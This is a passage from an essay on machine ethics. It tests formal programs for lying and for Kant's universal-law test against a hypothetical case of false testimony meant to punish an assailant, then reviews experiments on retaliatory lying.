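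In the other variant, the person asking is a good friend of Pablo's who is not "a murderer by nature" but has a private motive for killing Ramon. Pablo tells him that Ramon is at the cemetery. The hostile-hearer version of principialism forbids this lie because the friend is not a murderer and so still deserves the truth. The outcome version permits it because Pablo expects the truth to get Ramon killed.

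Icard and colleagues take the hostile-hearer version to be Constant's view, and conclude that the variant shows how his view differs from one about consequences. This seems to misread Constant. His principle concerns truths that injure others, and the truth about Ramon would injure Ramon whatever the friend's nature. Constant would therefore permit the lie, as the outcome version does. Ganascia's 2007 test was closer to Constant on this point.

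The hostile-hearer version is also hard to defend. In ordinary speech, a man who asks where Ramon is so that he can kill him has murderous intent, whatever label the programmer has given him. And someone the program marks as a murderer keeps that label even when he asks about the weather, so the exception as Icard and colleagues describe it would let Pablo lie about that too. A better rule would consider what the hearer means to do with the answer. But the program can't apply such a rule because it models only one person's decisions and treats everyone else's actions as reactions of the environment, without representing their intentions.

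### Vera in the witness box

This work doesn't cover lies told to punish someone, so applying the program to Vera requires adding a causal rule for courts. If Vera says she saw Karl at the scene and the court believes her, the court sends him to prison. Prison can count as a harm scored at −3, the same as a beating from the Falangists. If she answers truthfully, Karl goes free and no harm results, which scores 0.

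With these numbers, every theory forbids the lie. Deontologism forbids it because it is dishonest. The hostile-hearer exception does not apply because the court is not a murderer. The outcome exception does not apply either, because honesty scores 0 and the lie scores −3. Both versions of consequentialism forbid the lie for the same reason.

But with these numbers, punishing Karl counts the same as attacking an innocent man. Suppose the programmer adds +5 for deserved punishment and still counts the harm of prison. The lie now scores 2, so the outcome exception permits it and both versions of consequentialism require it. Deontologism and the hostile-hearer version still forbid it.

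Any value above 3 has this effect, unless the lie has some further cost. Icard and colleagues mention G. E. Moore's view that knowledge is valuable in itself, which would make a lie bad apart from any pain it causes. They ignored this cost because it was negligible beside a death. Nobody dies in Vera's case, so it is harder to ignore. If a loss to trust of 2 is included, as in the calculations about the detective, the results are:

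| Value of deserved punishment | Loss to trust | Total for the lie | Outcome version | Both versions of consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | Forbids it | Forbid it |
| +5 | 0 | +2 | Permits it | Require it |
| +5 | 2 | 0 | Forbids it | Permit it |

In the last row, the lie and the truth are tied at 0. Consequentialism permits the lie because it is at least as good as the truth, but the outcome exception doesn't apply because it requires the lie to be better. The two theories gave the same verdict on Vera and give different ones here, though few people would regard the difference between "at least as good" and "better" as an important moral question.

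A retributivist would say that the +5 is what was missing, and a critic of retributivism would say that it should be 0. The program can show what follows from either value, but it can't decide between them. Desert also requires Karl to be guilty, a condition that Pablo's case didn't have. If Vera has misunderstood his confession and he is innocent, the lie scores 2 on her beliefs and −3 on the facts, so expected consequentialism requires the lie and actual consequentialism forbids it. The program can't represent degrees of belief, such as Vera being 99 per cent sure, because each statement on a list is either true or false.

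Icard and colleagues informally call a motive maleficent when it aims to harm, and Vera's clearly does, since she wants Karl to suffer in prison. In the program, however, only killing violates the duty not to be maleficent, so her wish to have him locked up for twenty years breaks no rule. If the court could sentence him to death, even the outcome version would forbid the lie, whatever value the programmer gave to desert, because the duty not to be maleficent has no exception.

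If the programmer counts people who have committed violent crimes as hostile, Karl loses his claim to the truth under the hostile-hearer version. Vera's lie to him about the camera then becomes permissible, while the lie to the court remains forbidden. Many people would probably find that combination attractive. But the exception would cover Karl because of what he once did, not because he is still dangerous, and someone would have to decide when, if ever, he regains his claim to the truth.

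Even the classification of Vera's yes is incomplete. "I saw Karl at the scene" is false and she knows it, so it is an objective lie, the same type as Pablo's "Madrid". But Pablo wanted the Falangists to reach a false conclusion, and Vera wants the court to reach a true one. If the court asked her whether Karl was the attacker and she said yes, the program would classify her answer as an objective truth. The typology is applied to each statement separately, so it has no category for a false statement used as evidence for a true conclusion. It also wouldn't cover the dynamite that Quinlan planted, because that isn't a statement.

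## Kant's universal-law test in a theorem prover

None of the programs applied to Pablo or Vera so far contains the universal-law test, for which Kant is best known. Ganascia's Kantian program of 2007 checked only whether anybody would remain trustworthy. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, which first appeared in 2006, Powers (2011) considers what it would take to program the universal-law test. Powers asks only for "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and adds that a great many humans may do no better.

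Powers thought Kant's theory promising because it produces rules, which computers handle well. He considered three ways a machine could run the test. It could check maxims for consistency and sort them into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. It could add commonsense reasoning, so that a maxim holds by default but allows exceptions. Or it could fit each new maxim into a coherent system of maxims, much as a person fits a new belief in with old ones. Dyoub and colleagues point out that Powers discussed these options in the abstract but implemented none of them.

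Checking a maxim for consistency is not enough. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that such a test may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. "Testify falsely so that Karl is punished" contains no obvious contradiction, so it would pass. The program also needs information about what would happen if everybody acted that way.

Two computer scientists, Singh in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) and Olson in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), have since written logics that try to include this. Both use the practical-contradiction reading of Kant, which Korsgaard defended in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985).

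### Acts that defeat their own purpose

Under the practical-contradiction reading, a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone adopted the maxim. Under the main rival, the logical reading, it fails if the act would become impossible. Both readings condemn false promises, because the practice of promising would no longer exist if everyone made them.

The logical and practical readings of the test differ over acts that don't depend on a shared practice. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing would still be possible if every mother did this, so the act passes the test on the logical reading. It fails on the practical reading because the woman must be alive to sleep, and her own mother might have killed her in infancy. Olson's example is a woman who murders a rival candidate in order to get a job and keep it. If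 everyone did the same, somebody would murder her for the job, and she would not keep it.

(There is also a teleological reading, which says that murder conflicts with some natural purpose such as happiness. Olson avoids it because it assumes that people have such purposes.)

Revenge is harder for the practical reading to rule out. Suppose Vera breaks Karl's legs because she wants him to suffer. If everyone took revenge like this, Karl would still suffer, so the act would still achieve its purpose. The maxim fails only if her purpose includes something she would lose in such a world, such as her own safety, and she may not care about that. The test is more likely to rule out her maxim when she lies, because a lie usually needs somebody to believe it.

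### Singh's definitions

Singh worked in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that searches for and checks proofs. She added about a hundred lines of her own to a deontic logic in which every obligation is relative to a context, so O{A|B} means "A is obligatory given B".

In her system, a maxim has three parts: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. In one example, C is being short of cash, A is falsely promising to repay a loan, and G is getting money easily. She then defines the following:

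- A person wills the maxim if she does A in every world where C holds.
- The maxim is effective for her if G comes about exactly when she wills the maxim.
- The maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective for her when everyone wills it.
- If a well-formed maxim is not universalizable, it is forbidden.

If everyone wills the maxim, then so does the agent, and whether it is effective depends simply on whether the goal comes about.

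Singh's code departs from Kant in how it universalizes a maxim. It treats circumstances and goals as true or false of a whole world, and only the act varies from person to person. Universalizing the maxim about the loan therefore gives a world where everyone makes false promises so that *I* get money, whereas Kant's test needs a world where each person who is short of money makes false promises to get money for himself.

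A maxim must be well formed, which excludes principles such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh found that her axiom became inconsistent without this condition. She considered this a philosophical discovery because such a principle cannot guide anyone's action.

### The lie, the joke and the murderer

Singh argues that lying is forbidden because its maxim is not universalizable. A liar knowingly says something false, and her goal requires somebody to believe it. If everyone told the same falsehood, nobody would believe it (Singh calls this the convention of trust), so her goal would fail. The argument does not apply to jokes, which nobody needs to believe.

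For the murderer, Singh follows Korsgaard in treating the householder's maxim as one of lying to a liar. She makes three assumptions:

- The lie protects the victim only if the murderer believes that the victim is out.
- If someone thinks a statement is a lie, he does not believe it.
- If everyone adopts a maxim, then anyone who thinks another person is in the circumstances it describes expects that person to act on it.

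Together, these assumptions express Korsgaard's argument that a murderer who thinks his purpose is hidden will not expect a lie. Isabelle returned a proof that the lie is permissible but, according to a comment in Singh's code, the proof does not use these assumptions. It uses only the assumptions that the *murderer's* maxim is well formed and that he is at the door. It therefore does not prove Korsgaard's argument, which depends on what the murderer believes.

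The proof against lying has a similar gap, which Singh does not mention. Its printed steps use neither the assumption that the maxim is a lie nor the convention of trust. They rely on the maxim being well formed, and the gap seems to come from how she wrote that condition. She explains that the circumstances (C) must not already contain the act (A) or the goal (G). To express this, the formula should say that C can hold without A or G. As printed, it says that in every world, C holds, the agent does not do A, and G does not come about.

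There is then no world in which everyone wills a well-formed maxim, because nobody ever does the act. Any claim about every such world is therefore true, including the claim that the maxim is ineffective there. As a result, the printed axioms forbid every well-formed maxim, including one of telling the truth. The same steps would forbid a well-formed joke, yet Singh's system also proves that joking is permissible. Her assumptions about jokes probably contradict one another, in which case any statement would follow from them.

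The repair looks easy, and if the condition were written as Singh explains it, the proof would depend on her argument from trust. Somebody would have to run the proofs again and check that the new axiom is consistent. Singh chose a theorem prover partly because it can list the facts used in a proof, and that list reveals the problem. Isabelle guarantees that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but it may follow for a reason the programmer never intended.

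She also wrote eight tests of how well a formalization fits Kant's ethics. The underlying logic alone passed none, a formalization that Moshe Kroy published in 1976 passed two, and hers passed all eight. Kroy's version passed its two because it was stronger than the underlying logic and because its obligations apply equally to everyone. Singh used the tests while developing her system, so its perfect score is not very surprising. One test requires a program to judge maxims, which neither of the other two systems takes as input. Two others require that it can forbid acts such as false promises and killings, which is easy for a system that forbids every well-formed maxim. Another requires that duties never conflict, so it rules out Herbie's predicament in advance.

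### Olson's universal law

Olson released his logic in April 2026 as a preprint, before peer review. His maxims have only two parts, an act and a purpose. In the main example, a woman considers falsely promising her friend repayment in order to get money to travel.

To test a maxim, Olson first turns it into a universal law by replacing the names in it with variables. The agent, and anyone named in the purpose, become "everyone". Anyone else named in the act becomes "someone". The borrower's maxim becomes

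∀a₁: Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂: Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))

or in words: everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. Unlike Singh's version, each person here promises for his or her own sake.

The agent then wills this law and her own maxim together, and the maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows. *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* defends a similar reading of Kant, on which a person must be able to will the maxim as her own and as a universal law at the same time.

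Under the rules for willing, nobody can will both a thing and its opposite, and anyone who wills something also wills what follows from it. Anyone who acts on a maxim does the act, wills the purpose and believes the act is a cause of the purpose.

The proof about the borrower also needs three facts:

- **B1.** Somebody else wants travel money.
- **B2.** A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the hearer believes it.
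- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then runs as follows:

1. The borrower wills the universal law.
2. By B1, somebody else wants travel money, so she wills a world where somebody makes a false promise.
3. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
4. By B2, such promises therefore get nobody any money.
5. So she wills that her own false promise does not get her the money.
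6. But she also wills her maxim, so she wills that her false promise does get her the money.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so her maxim is impermissible.

Each step follows, but B3 is much too strong. People make false promises every day, and lenders still lend. B3 also makes the universal law unnecessary. To act on her maxim, the borrower has to make a false promise, and by B3 a single false promise anywhere stops everyone from believing any promise. So lines 3 to 7 follow from her maxim alone, without lines 1 and 2. By this proof, her maxim would fail even if nobody else ever lied, which is not Kant's objection.

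A weaker fact would fix this, namely that if *everyone* who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes them. One borrower's lie would then not harm the practice, and the contradiction would appear only when she wills the law. Olson recognises the general difficulty that practices such as promising survive occasional breaches. He plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most", since the logic now has only "all" and "some".

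### Maxims tailored to pass

Olson deliberately left circumstances out of maxims, though he knows that many philosophers include them. If a person may add any circumstances, she can tailor her maxim until it passes. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." There are too few John Does for their lies to affect anyone's trust, so the maxim passes although it plainly shouldn't.

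Olson's format leaves out circumstances, so it cannot express Korsgaard's defence of the householder. Her maxim is to lie to a person who is trying to deceive you, but the format has no place for "who is trying to deceive you". It allows only a maxim such as "lie to this man in order to save my friend." In the universal version, everyone who wants to save a friend lies to somebody. If listeners learned to distrust anyone with a friend in danger, the lie would not work and the maxim would fail the test.

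Olson lets programmers introduce new acts freely, so a programmer could get round this by adding an act called `lieToDeceiver`, but could just as easily add `lieWhileNamedJohnDoe`. Olson's own example of a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life also depends on circumstances. He says the test permits the surgery because it would still save lives if everyone performed it. The same is true of surgery on a patient who refuses it, so if her consent matters, the maxim has to mention it.

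### Vera's maxim

Olson does not discuss lies told to punish people, but version 1 of Vera's case fits his format:

For(Does(vera, testifyFalsely(court, karl)), Punished(karl))

Since Karl is part of the purpose, his name becomes a variable as well, and the universal law is

∀a₁, a₂: Wills(a₁, Punished(a₂)) → ∃a₃: Does(a₁, testifyFalsely(a₃, a₂))

Under the universalized maxim, everyone who wants someone punished testifies falsely against that person in some court. Courts would stop believing accusers, and false testimony would no longer get anyone punished. The test forbids Vera's lie because she would will both that it works and that it doesn't.

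The verdict depends on four facts about courts and accusers:

- People other than Vera want somebody punished.
- False testimony gets a person punished only if the court believes it.
- Courts would know about the general practice.
- Courts that knew about it would stop believing accusers.

Courts generally convict only when they believe the accusation, though a corrupt judge may convict without believing it. The claim that courts would know about the lying corresponds to Singh's assumption about what people expect once everyone adopts a maxim, which she calls the heaviest of her three assumptions. Courts would very plausibly lose trust in accusers, because under this law even a witness who saw the crime would testify falsely if she wanted the culprit punished, so no accuser with a motive would be worth believing.

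Vera will object that she wants a *guilty* man punished. Olson's format lets her add guilt to the purpose, but the addition doesn't help her. Nearly everyone who wants somebody punished believes he is guilty, so courts would hear almost as many lies as before.

Vera might reply with another of Olson's results. He shows that a person who never helps others, so that she can have leisure, wills a world in which nobody would have helped her, although no one survives without help. Vera therefore has a duty to help people, and her brother needs help. But Olson follows Kant in treating this as a wide duty to help some people sometimes, whereas the duty not to make false promises is strict. She can fulfil the wide duty by caring for her brother without committing perjury.

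Singh's format lets Vera state a more specific maxim. If someone repaired the condition on well-formed maxims and circumstances applied person by person, her maxim could be: "When a man has privately confessed a serious assault to me and there is no other evidence, I will testify that I saw him there, so that he is punished."

Suppose, using invented figures, that courts hear 10,000 accusing witnesses a year, of whom 6,000 want the accused punished and 20 are in Vera's position. If everyone adopted the broad maxim, at least 6,000 of the 10,000 accusations would be false testimony, and courts would stop relying on them. If everyone adopted the narrow maxim, it would add 20 false accounts, or one in 500. Courts would hardly notice, so the lie would still work and the test would not forbid it.

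That conclusion might be premature, because a court can see part of Vera's circumstances. It knows when one witness is the only evidence. If only 100 trials a year are like that, her maxim puts 20 lies into them, and a court might well refuse to convict on such testimony, so her lie would fail. If the same 20 lies were spread over 2,000 such trials, her lie would probably succeed. A theorem prover could derive either result, but someone has to supply the number of trials.

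The test may give a different result for version 2 even without a narrow description. If everyone who wanted a confession told stories about cameras, culprits would distrust those stories, but Karl can doubt Vera's story and still confess. If he expects three years in prison for confessing and ten if a recording convicts him, he does better to confess when the chance that the recording exists is above 0.3. If four in ten such stories are true even in a world full of bluffers, he will confess, and Vera's act achieves its purpose. If only one in ten is true, he will keep quiet and the maxim fails.

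Singh's definitions have an odd result here. She counts a maxim as a lie if its goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood, and a knowing falsehood as a joke if its goal does not require belief. Vera's goal requires only that the camera worry Karl, so her story to him would count as a joke.

### Using the court as a means

Kant's formula of humanity forbids using people merely as a means. On Korsgaard's account, both of Vera's lies violate it because nobody can consent to being deceived. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned the formula into a program. They weren't trying to get Kant exactly right, and their version does not mention consent.

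The programmer lists the possible acts, their consequences, the agent's goals, and whom each event affects positively or negatively. An act treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. It treats her as a means if something that helps bring about a goal affects her at all. On a stricter reading, any direct consequence that affects her is enough. The act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

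This rule is demanding. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everyone benefits, but the program forbids the gift because Alice's happiness is only Bob's way of pleasing Celia. If Bob also makes Alice's happiness a goal, the gift becomes permissible. Similarly, a taxi passenger must make the driver's earnings one of his goals. Lindner and Bentzen even accept that a person defending himself against a potential murderer must make keeping the attacker out of jail one of his goals.

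In version 1, Vera treats the judge as a means because her false testimony affects the judge and brings about Karl's imprisonment. None of her goals benefits the judge, so the program classifies the lie as forbidden. Her goal also harms Karl, which is another obstacle to permitting the lie.

Changing the goals or the list of effects changes these results:

| Vera's act and goals | Is the judge an end? | Is Karl an end? | Verdict |
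|---|---|---|---|
| She lies so that Karl goes to prison | No | No | Forbidden |
| She lies for that, and so that the judge reaches the right verdict | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| The same, with prison counted as good for Karl | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| She honestly reports the confession so that Karl goes to prison | No | No | Forbidden |

The table is based on the assumption that a right verdict is good for the judge. If Vera sincerely wants him to reach one, the program does not rule out her deceiving him, because the deception is only a step towards her goals and not one of them. This is a serious failing in a version of the formula of humanity. Korsgaard objected that the judge could not agree to being deceived, even if it did him good.

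The verdict in the last row is worse. There, unlike in Vera's case, her report would be enough to convict Karl. The program still forbids her to tell the truth, because she wants Karl to go to prison. It would forbid a judge to sentence Karl for the same reason. Kant believed that courts must punish criminals because they deserve it, so he could not have accepted this. A programmer can avoid this verdict by counting deserved punishment as good for the person who suffers it. Vera's case supports Olson's objection that Lindner and Bentzen rest their verdicts on an informal and subjective notion of how acts affect people.

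### Who writes the maxim

Singh and Olson both assume that someone has already written the maxim, but almost any act fits several maxims. Slate Star Codex's *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability* (2014) gives the example of a policewoman arresting a robber. Her maxim could be that police officers should arrest robbers, or that police officers should arrest people. She makes the same arrest under either maxim, but universalizing the second would be a disaster.

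Kant's test can forbid an innocent act or permit a wrong one if the act is badly described. Critics worry that it forbids a man to marry another man, because reproduction would stop if all men did so. Singh reports the usual reply, that the man's real maxim is to marry the person he loves. Olson notes that someone could truthfully describe a murder as destroying a collection of cells, and the murder might then pass the test.

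The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made this criticism in 1958, using lying as her example. She thought Kant had never considered that a lie could be relevantly described as anything but a lie, and that his test was useless without some rule about which descriptions are relevant. O'Neill takes up her criticisms in a chapter on relevant descriptions in *From Principles to Practice*.

Onora O'Neill's answer is that a maxim is the principle a person really acts on, so Vera cannot pick whichever wording passes the test. Having the name John Doe, for example, is nobody's reason for lying. If Vera would still lie when Karl had never confessed and she merely suspected him, or when there was other evidence but she thought it too weak, she is really acting on the broad maxim rather than the narrow one. This is a good answer to deliberate tailoring, but it doesn't exclude the narrow maxim if Vera really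 would lie only after a confession and only where no other evidence existed. A program would also have to find out what she would do in cases she has never faced, and an angry person's own prediction isn't very reliable.

Barbara Herman answers that people come to the test already able to see which features of a situation matter morally, because they have learned what she calls rules of moral salience as they grew up. Vera knows from such rules that deceiving a court needs a justification and that her own name is irrelevant. Vaccarino Bremner, in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, finds a similar resource in Kant's own theory of reflective judgment, which concerns picking out the particulars that matter.

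Herman's answer deals with John Doe more directly than O'Neill's, and it is probably closer to how people think. Its implications for Vera are less clear. Karl's guilt is surely relevant, but the lack of other evidence could count either way. It explains why she is tempted to lie, but is also the usual reason for letting a defendant go. Two people with a decent upbringing could disagree about whether the lack of evidence belongs in her maxim.

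A programmer who follows Herman has to write down the rules of salience or have the machine learn them. Singh suggests using either heuristics for "moral closeness" or machine learning to produce the maxims. Either approach gives up part of Kant's appeal to programmers. Olson wanted a test that would work without a list of human moral intuitions, but he concedes that his logic may only reduce the need for them.

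Singh is more optimistic, and says that Kantians have nearly settled their debates about what a maxim is and how to interpret the test. But Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, reports "an overwhelming consensus" that the test fails as a procedure for deciding which actions are right. Vera's case supports this view, because the test may forbid one of her maxims and allow the other, even though the broad and narrow maxims describe the same words to the same court.

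## People who lie to retaliate: what the experiments found

Singh and Olson had to assume how people would behave if everyone adopted Vera's maxim. Economists and psychologists have measured how people behave when they can lie to someone who has treated them badly. These data could help a program predict what people in Vera's position will do, though the experiments involve small sums of money rather than prison.

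### A game with a chance to lie back

In *Deception and reciprocity*, Alempaki, Doğan and Saccardo (2018) paired up 560 people at the University of Nottingham. One member of each pair, the giver, received 10 tokens worth 50 pence each and could send 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of them to the other, the responder. The experimenters tripled the tokens sent, so a responder whose giver sent all 10 received 30.

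An experimenter then rolled a die in front of the responder, who told the giver what number had come up. The giver had not seen the die and had to name a number. If he named the right one, both players earned 10 tokens. If he named a wrong one, he earned only 4, and the responder's earnings depended on the version of the game:

- In the selfish version the responder earned 12, so a successful lie gained her 2 tokens.
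- In the spiteful version she earned 9, so a successful lie cost her 1 token and cost the giver 6.

Responders chose a message for each amount the giver might send. Some played a variant in which they chose directly between the two sets of payments, without having to lie. Others played a variant in which a random draw determined the first payment, so a responder who got nothing had no reason to blame the giver.

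| | Giver sent nothing | Giver sent everything |
|---|---|---|
| Told the selfish lie | 80.9% | 17.0% |
| Chose the same payments directly | 93.5% | 28.3% |
| Told the selfish lie after a random draw | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| Told the spiteful lie | 56.3% | Close to 0 |
| Told the spiteful lie after a random draw | 15.2% | Close to 0 |

Between these extremes, lying fell as givers sent more. Alempaki and colleagues fitted a straight line to the data. By that estimate, about 64 per cent of people tell the selfish lie after the giver sends 2 tokens, 50 per cent after 4, 37 per cent after 6 and 23 per cent after 8. For the spiteful lie, the corresponding figures are about 40, 30, 20 and 9 per cent.

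The selfish lies are poor evidence of revenge. Nearly 70 per cent of responders told a selfish lie after a random draw left them with nothing. The share rose to 80.9 per cent when the giver had chosen to leave them with nothing, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Kindness had a clearer effect, since responders lied much less after a generous gift than after an equally large payment from the draw.

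The spiteful lies are much better evidence. More than half of responders gave up a token to hurt a giver who had chosen to send nothing, but only 15.2 per cent did so when the giver had not made the choice. However, they were not willing to pay much. When the spiteful lie cost 2 tokens in an earlier version of the game, too few people told it for Alempaki and colleagues to draw firm conclusions.

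### Whether lying itself puts people off

Some people would take the extra 2 tokens but would not lie to get them. Economists call this reluctance a moral cost of lying. Alempaki and colleagues found it for selfish lies, since responders chose the same payments more often when they could do so without having to lie. They found no evidence of it for spiteful lies, which responders told about as often as they chose the same payments without having to lie.

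They suggest that a person who profits from a lie meant as punishment may worry that he looks greedy, to himself and to others, while a person who pays to lie doesn't have this worry. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what responders thought about their own motives.

The data also don't establish that people have no moral reluctance to tell spiteful lies. Fewer than 50 responders played each variant. After the giver sent nothing, the fitted rate of direct choice was 5 percentage points *below* the rate of lying, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. The data are therefore compatible with direct choice being anywhere from 24 points less common than lying to 14 points more common, and a 14-point gap would be a real reluctance to lie. There is better evidence that people are less reluctant to tell spiteful lies than selfish ones, because that difference was statistically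 significant.

Alempaki and colleagues also tested the economists Hurkens and Kartik's conjecture that some people never lie and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the result. If that were true, the same share of those who wanted the unequal payment would lie for it however the giver had treated them. The share was 86.5 per cent after the giver sent nothing (80.9 divided by 93.5) and about 60 per cent after he sent everything. Alempaki and colleagues conclude that people have a stronger moral aversion to lying to someone who has been kind.

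The drop was statistically significant in their test, but the lower figure depends on very few people. Judging by the percentages, 8 of 47 responders lied to a giver who had sent everything, and 13 of 46 chose the unequal payment directly. If three more had lied, the lower figure would have been about 83 per cent.

Responders also varied widely in when they lied. Of those who could tell the selfish lie, 21.5 per cent never did, 20.4 per cent always did, and 48.4 per cent switched from lying to honesty as the giver became kinder. A program based on an absolute ban on lying would predict the first group perfectly but most of the others badly.

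### Being cheated and being short-changed

Karl did more than treat Vera's brother ungenerously, and people may respond differently to different wrongs. In *Revenge is not blind*, Peleg, Hochman and colleagues (2021) compared keeping an unfair share of some money with lying about how much money there was.

In their first study, 197 students at Tel Aviv University received an offer to share a pot of money and could accept it or reject it, in which case neither side got anything. The offer was for half the pot or a fifth of it. After deciding, some students learned that the other player had lied and that the pot held 25 shekels instead of 10. (The other player was in fact a computer program.)

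The students then looked at 100 arrangements of dots and reported which side of the screen had more. Reporting one side paid more whether or not the answer was right, and the money came out of the other player's earnings. Peleg and colleagues measured cheating as the percentage of errors that paid more minus the percentage that paid less, so an honest person who made mistakes in both directions would score about zero.

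Among the 110 students who had accepted the offer, the average score was 50.7 against a player who had been both unfair and dishonest, 24.0 against one who had been fair and honest, and 20.6 against one who had been only unfair. Students who had rejected an unfair offer cheated about equally whether or not the other player had lied, possibly because they felt they had already taken revenge.

This study has two weaknesses. An offer of 5 shekels that seemed fair turned out to be unfair once the student learned that the pot held 25, so no player was dishonest but fair. Also, only 18 students accepted an offer that was unfair but honest. People who accept such offers may be unusually forgiving, which would also explain why they cheated so little.

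The second study, with 231 people online, was better designed. Everyone received the same amount and nobody could reject it, so cheating on the dots was the only way to retaliate:

| Other player | Average cheating score |
|---|---|
| Fair and honest | 15.5 |
| Unfair but honest | 25.5 |
| Fair but dishonest | 29.9 |
| Unfair and dishonest | 37.3 |

On average, dishonesty raised the score by about 13 points and unfairness by about 9. Dishonesty accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in cheating (partial η² = 0.032, p = 0.007) and unfairness for 1.5 per cent (p = 0.067). The dishonest but fair player provoked 0.38 standard deviations more cheating than the fair and honest player, and the unfair and dishonest player provoked 0.60 more.

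Peleg and colleagues conclude that dishonesty drives retaliatory cheating more than unfairness does. The averages fit this conclusion, but they report no direct test of 13 against 9. One effect can be statistically significant and the other narrowly miss significance without the first being larger. The two wrongs are also hard to separate, because participants in a 203-person pilot rated dishonest players as less fair and unfair players as less honest.

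In the first study, the students also took a lie-detector test, which measured sweat on their fingers while they answered questions about whether they had cheated. The arousal index averaged 0.70 for students whom the other player had treated well, 0.31 for those who had met an unfair player, and 0.39 for those whose player was both unfair and dishonest. Peleg and colleagues suggest that any mistreatment lets people cheat in return with a clear conscience. But heavy cheaters were no more aroused than light cheaters (p = 0.97), so the test may not have detected cheating, which would make it weak evidence about whether anyone felt guilty for it.

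These experiments match the two versions of Vera's case surprisingly well in who is lied to, although neither was designed to. Alempaki's responders lied to the person who had treated them badly, as Vera lies to Karl. Peleg's participants gave false answers to the experimenters, and the other player was worse off as a result, much as Vera lies to a court and Karl goes to prison. At least in a laboratory, people will deceive an innocent third party in a way that harms a wrongdoer.

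Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated, and related experiments have produced conflicting results. Alempaki and colleagues cite one study in which people cheated the experimenter more after another participant had treated them unkindly, and another in which unfair treatment by the experimenter had no effect. *Lying and Reciprocity* (2018) describes a large online experiment with two-player contests that varied what the second player knew about the first player's lying. Second players did not respond to lies by lying, but they did reciprocate in a version where they could improve their chances without lying. Whether people lie to retaliate may therefore depend heavily on the game.

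### What observers think

Vera acts for her brother, but none of these participants lied for someone else. The closest research concerns revenge without lies. In *Investigating Relationships Between Moral Foundations and Support for Revenge*, Wang, Law and colleagues ran two studies with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. They distinguish "individualizing" values, which concern harm and fairness, from "binding" values, which concern loyalty, authority and purity.

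Among 299 Americans in the first study, people with stronger individualizing values were less inclined to take revenge themselves (r = −0.21). People with stronger binding values were more likely to agree that society should punish offenders to make them suffer or to get even (r = 0.37).

In the second study, 852 people read that the friends of a victim of rape or molestation had either attacked the perpetrator or exposed him on the internet. This time, people with stronger individualizing values thought both the attack (r = 0.18) and the exposure (r = 0.17) were more justified. Those with stronger binding values were more inclined to blame the victim. A program that had learned from the first study that people who care about harm dislike revenge would have predicted the second study's results wrongly. The correlations are small: r = 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the differences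 between people.

On average, participants rated how justified the attack was at 5.2 out of 7 and the exposure at 5.7, so most would probably have some sympathy for Vera's aim. But the friends who exposed the perpetrator told the truth about him. The questions also called the victim "the revenger" although the friends took the revenge, so it is harder to know whose conduct participants were judging.

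Other experiments show that uninvolved people will pay to punish liars. In *Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment*, observers gave up more money to punish a player who had broken his word about sharing than one who had merely shared unequally. Konishi and Ohtsubo (2015), in *Does dishonesty really invite third-party punishment?*, caution that observers in such experiments may simply envy the player who ended up with more. These observers also punished openly. There appears to be no published experiment in which people lie, as Vera does, to punish someone for what he did to a third person.

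People excuse some lies, even by strangers. In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) asked participants to judge a player who could lie about a number and give up 25 cents so that his partner got a dollar instead of nothing. In their first study, 196 participants rated the moral character of a player who told this lie at 5.03 out of 7, compared with 4.30 for one who told the truth and kept the 25 cents.

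The second study, with 211 participants, separated the player's intention from the result by having a computer sometimes reverse his message. Intentions had the largest effect on judgments of character, honesty had a smaller one, and the actual result had none. In the third, with 269 participants, a lie that helped the partner raised the rating from 3.90 to 4.88, but a lie that made no difference to the partner lowered it from 4.64 to 3.62. The ratings did not depend on whether the liar lost anything by lying.

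The liars whom participants admired in Levine and Schweitzer's study helped the people they deceived, so the result does not cover Vera's lies. Her lie to Karl is meant to hurt him, and her lie to the court does not obviously help the judge. She wants to help her brother, but the study did not test lies that help one person by harming another. A program trained on these judgments might learn that good intentions excuse lies in general, even though participants approved only of lies meant to help the person deceived.

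### A model of the choice

A simple model can represent the choice to lie in these games. Let m be the money a person gains by lying, r the value to him of hurting the other player, and c the moral cost he feels in lying, all measured in tokens. He lies if

m + r > c

and if he can choose the payments directly, he takes the unequal ones whenever m + r > 0. The value of r can be negative, for example if the other player has been kind and he wants to reward him.

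If nobody cared about retaliation, r would be 0 and nobody would tell the spiteful lie, because m is −1. More than half of Alempaki's responders told this lie after receiving nothing, so their r must have been above 1.

The spiteful lies also cause trouble for the idea that c is fixed. Suppose four responders have received nothing and value retaliation at 0, 2, 4 and 6 tokens. In the selfish game, the unequal payments are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 to them, and in the spiteful game −1, 1, 3 and 5. The table shows how many would choose those payments directly, and how many would lie to get them if c is 2.5:

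| Game | Choose directly | Lie, if c is always 2.5 | Lie, if c is 2.5 only when the lie pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Spiteful | 3 | 2 | 3 |

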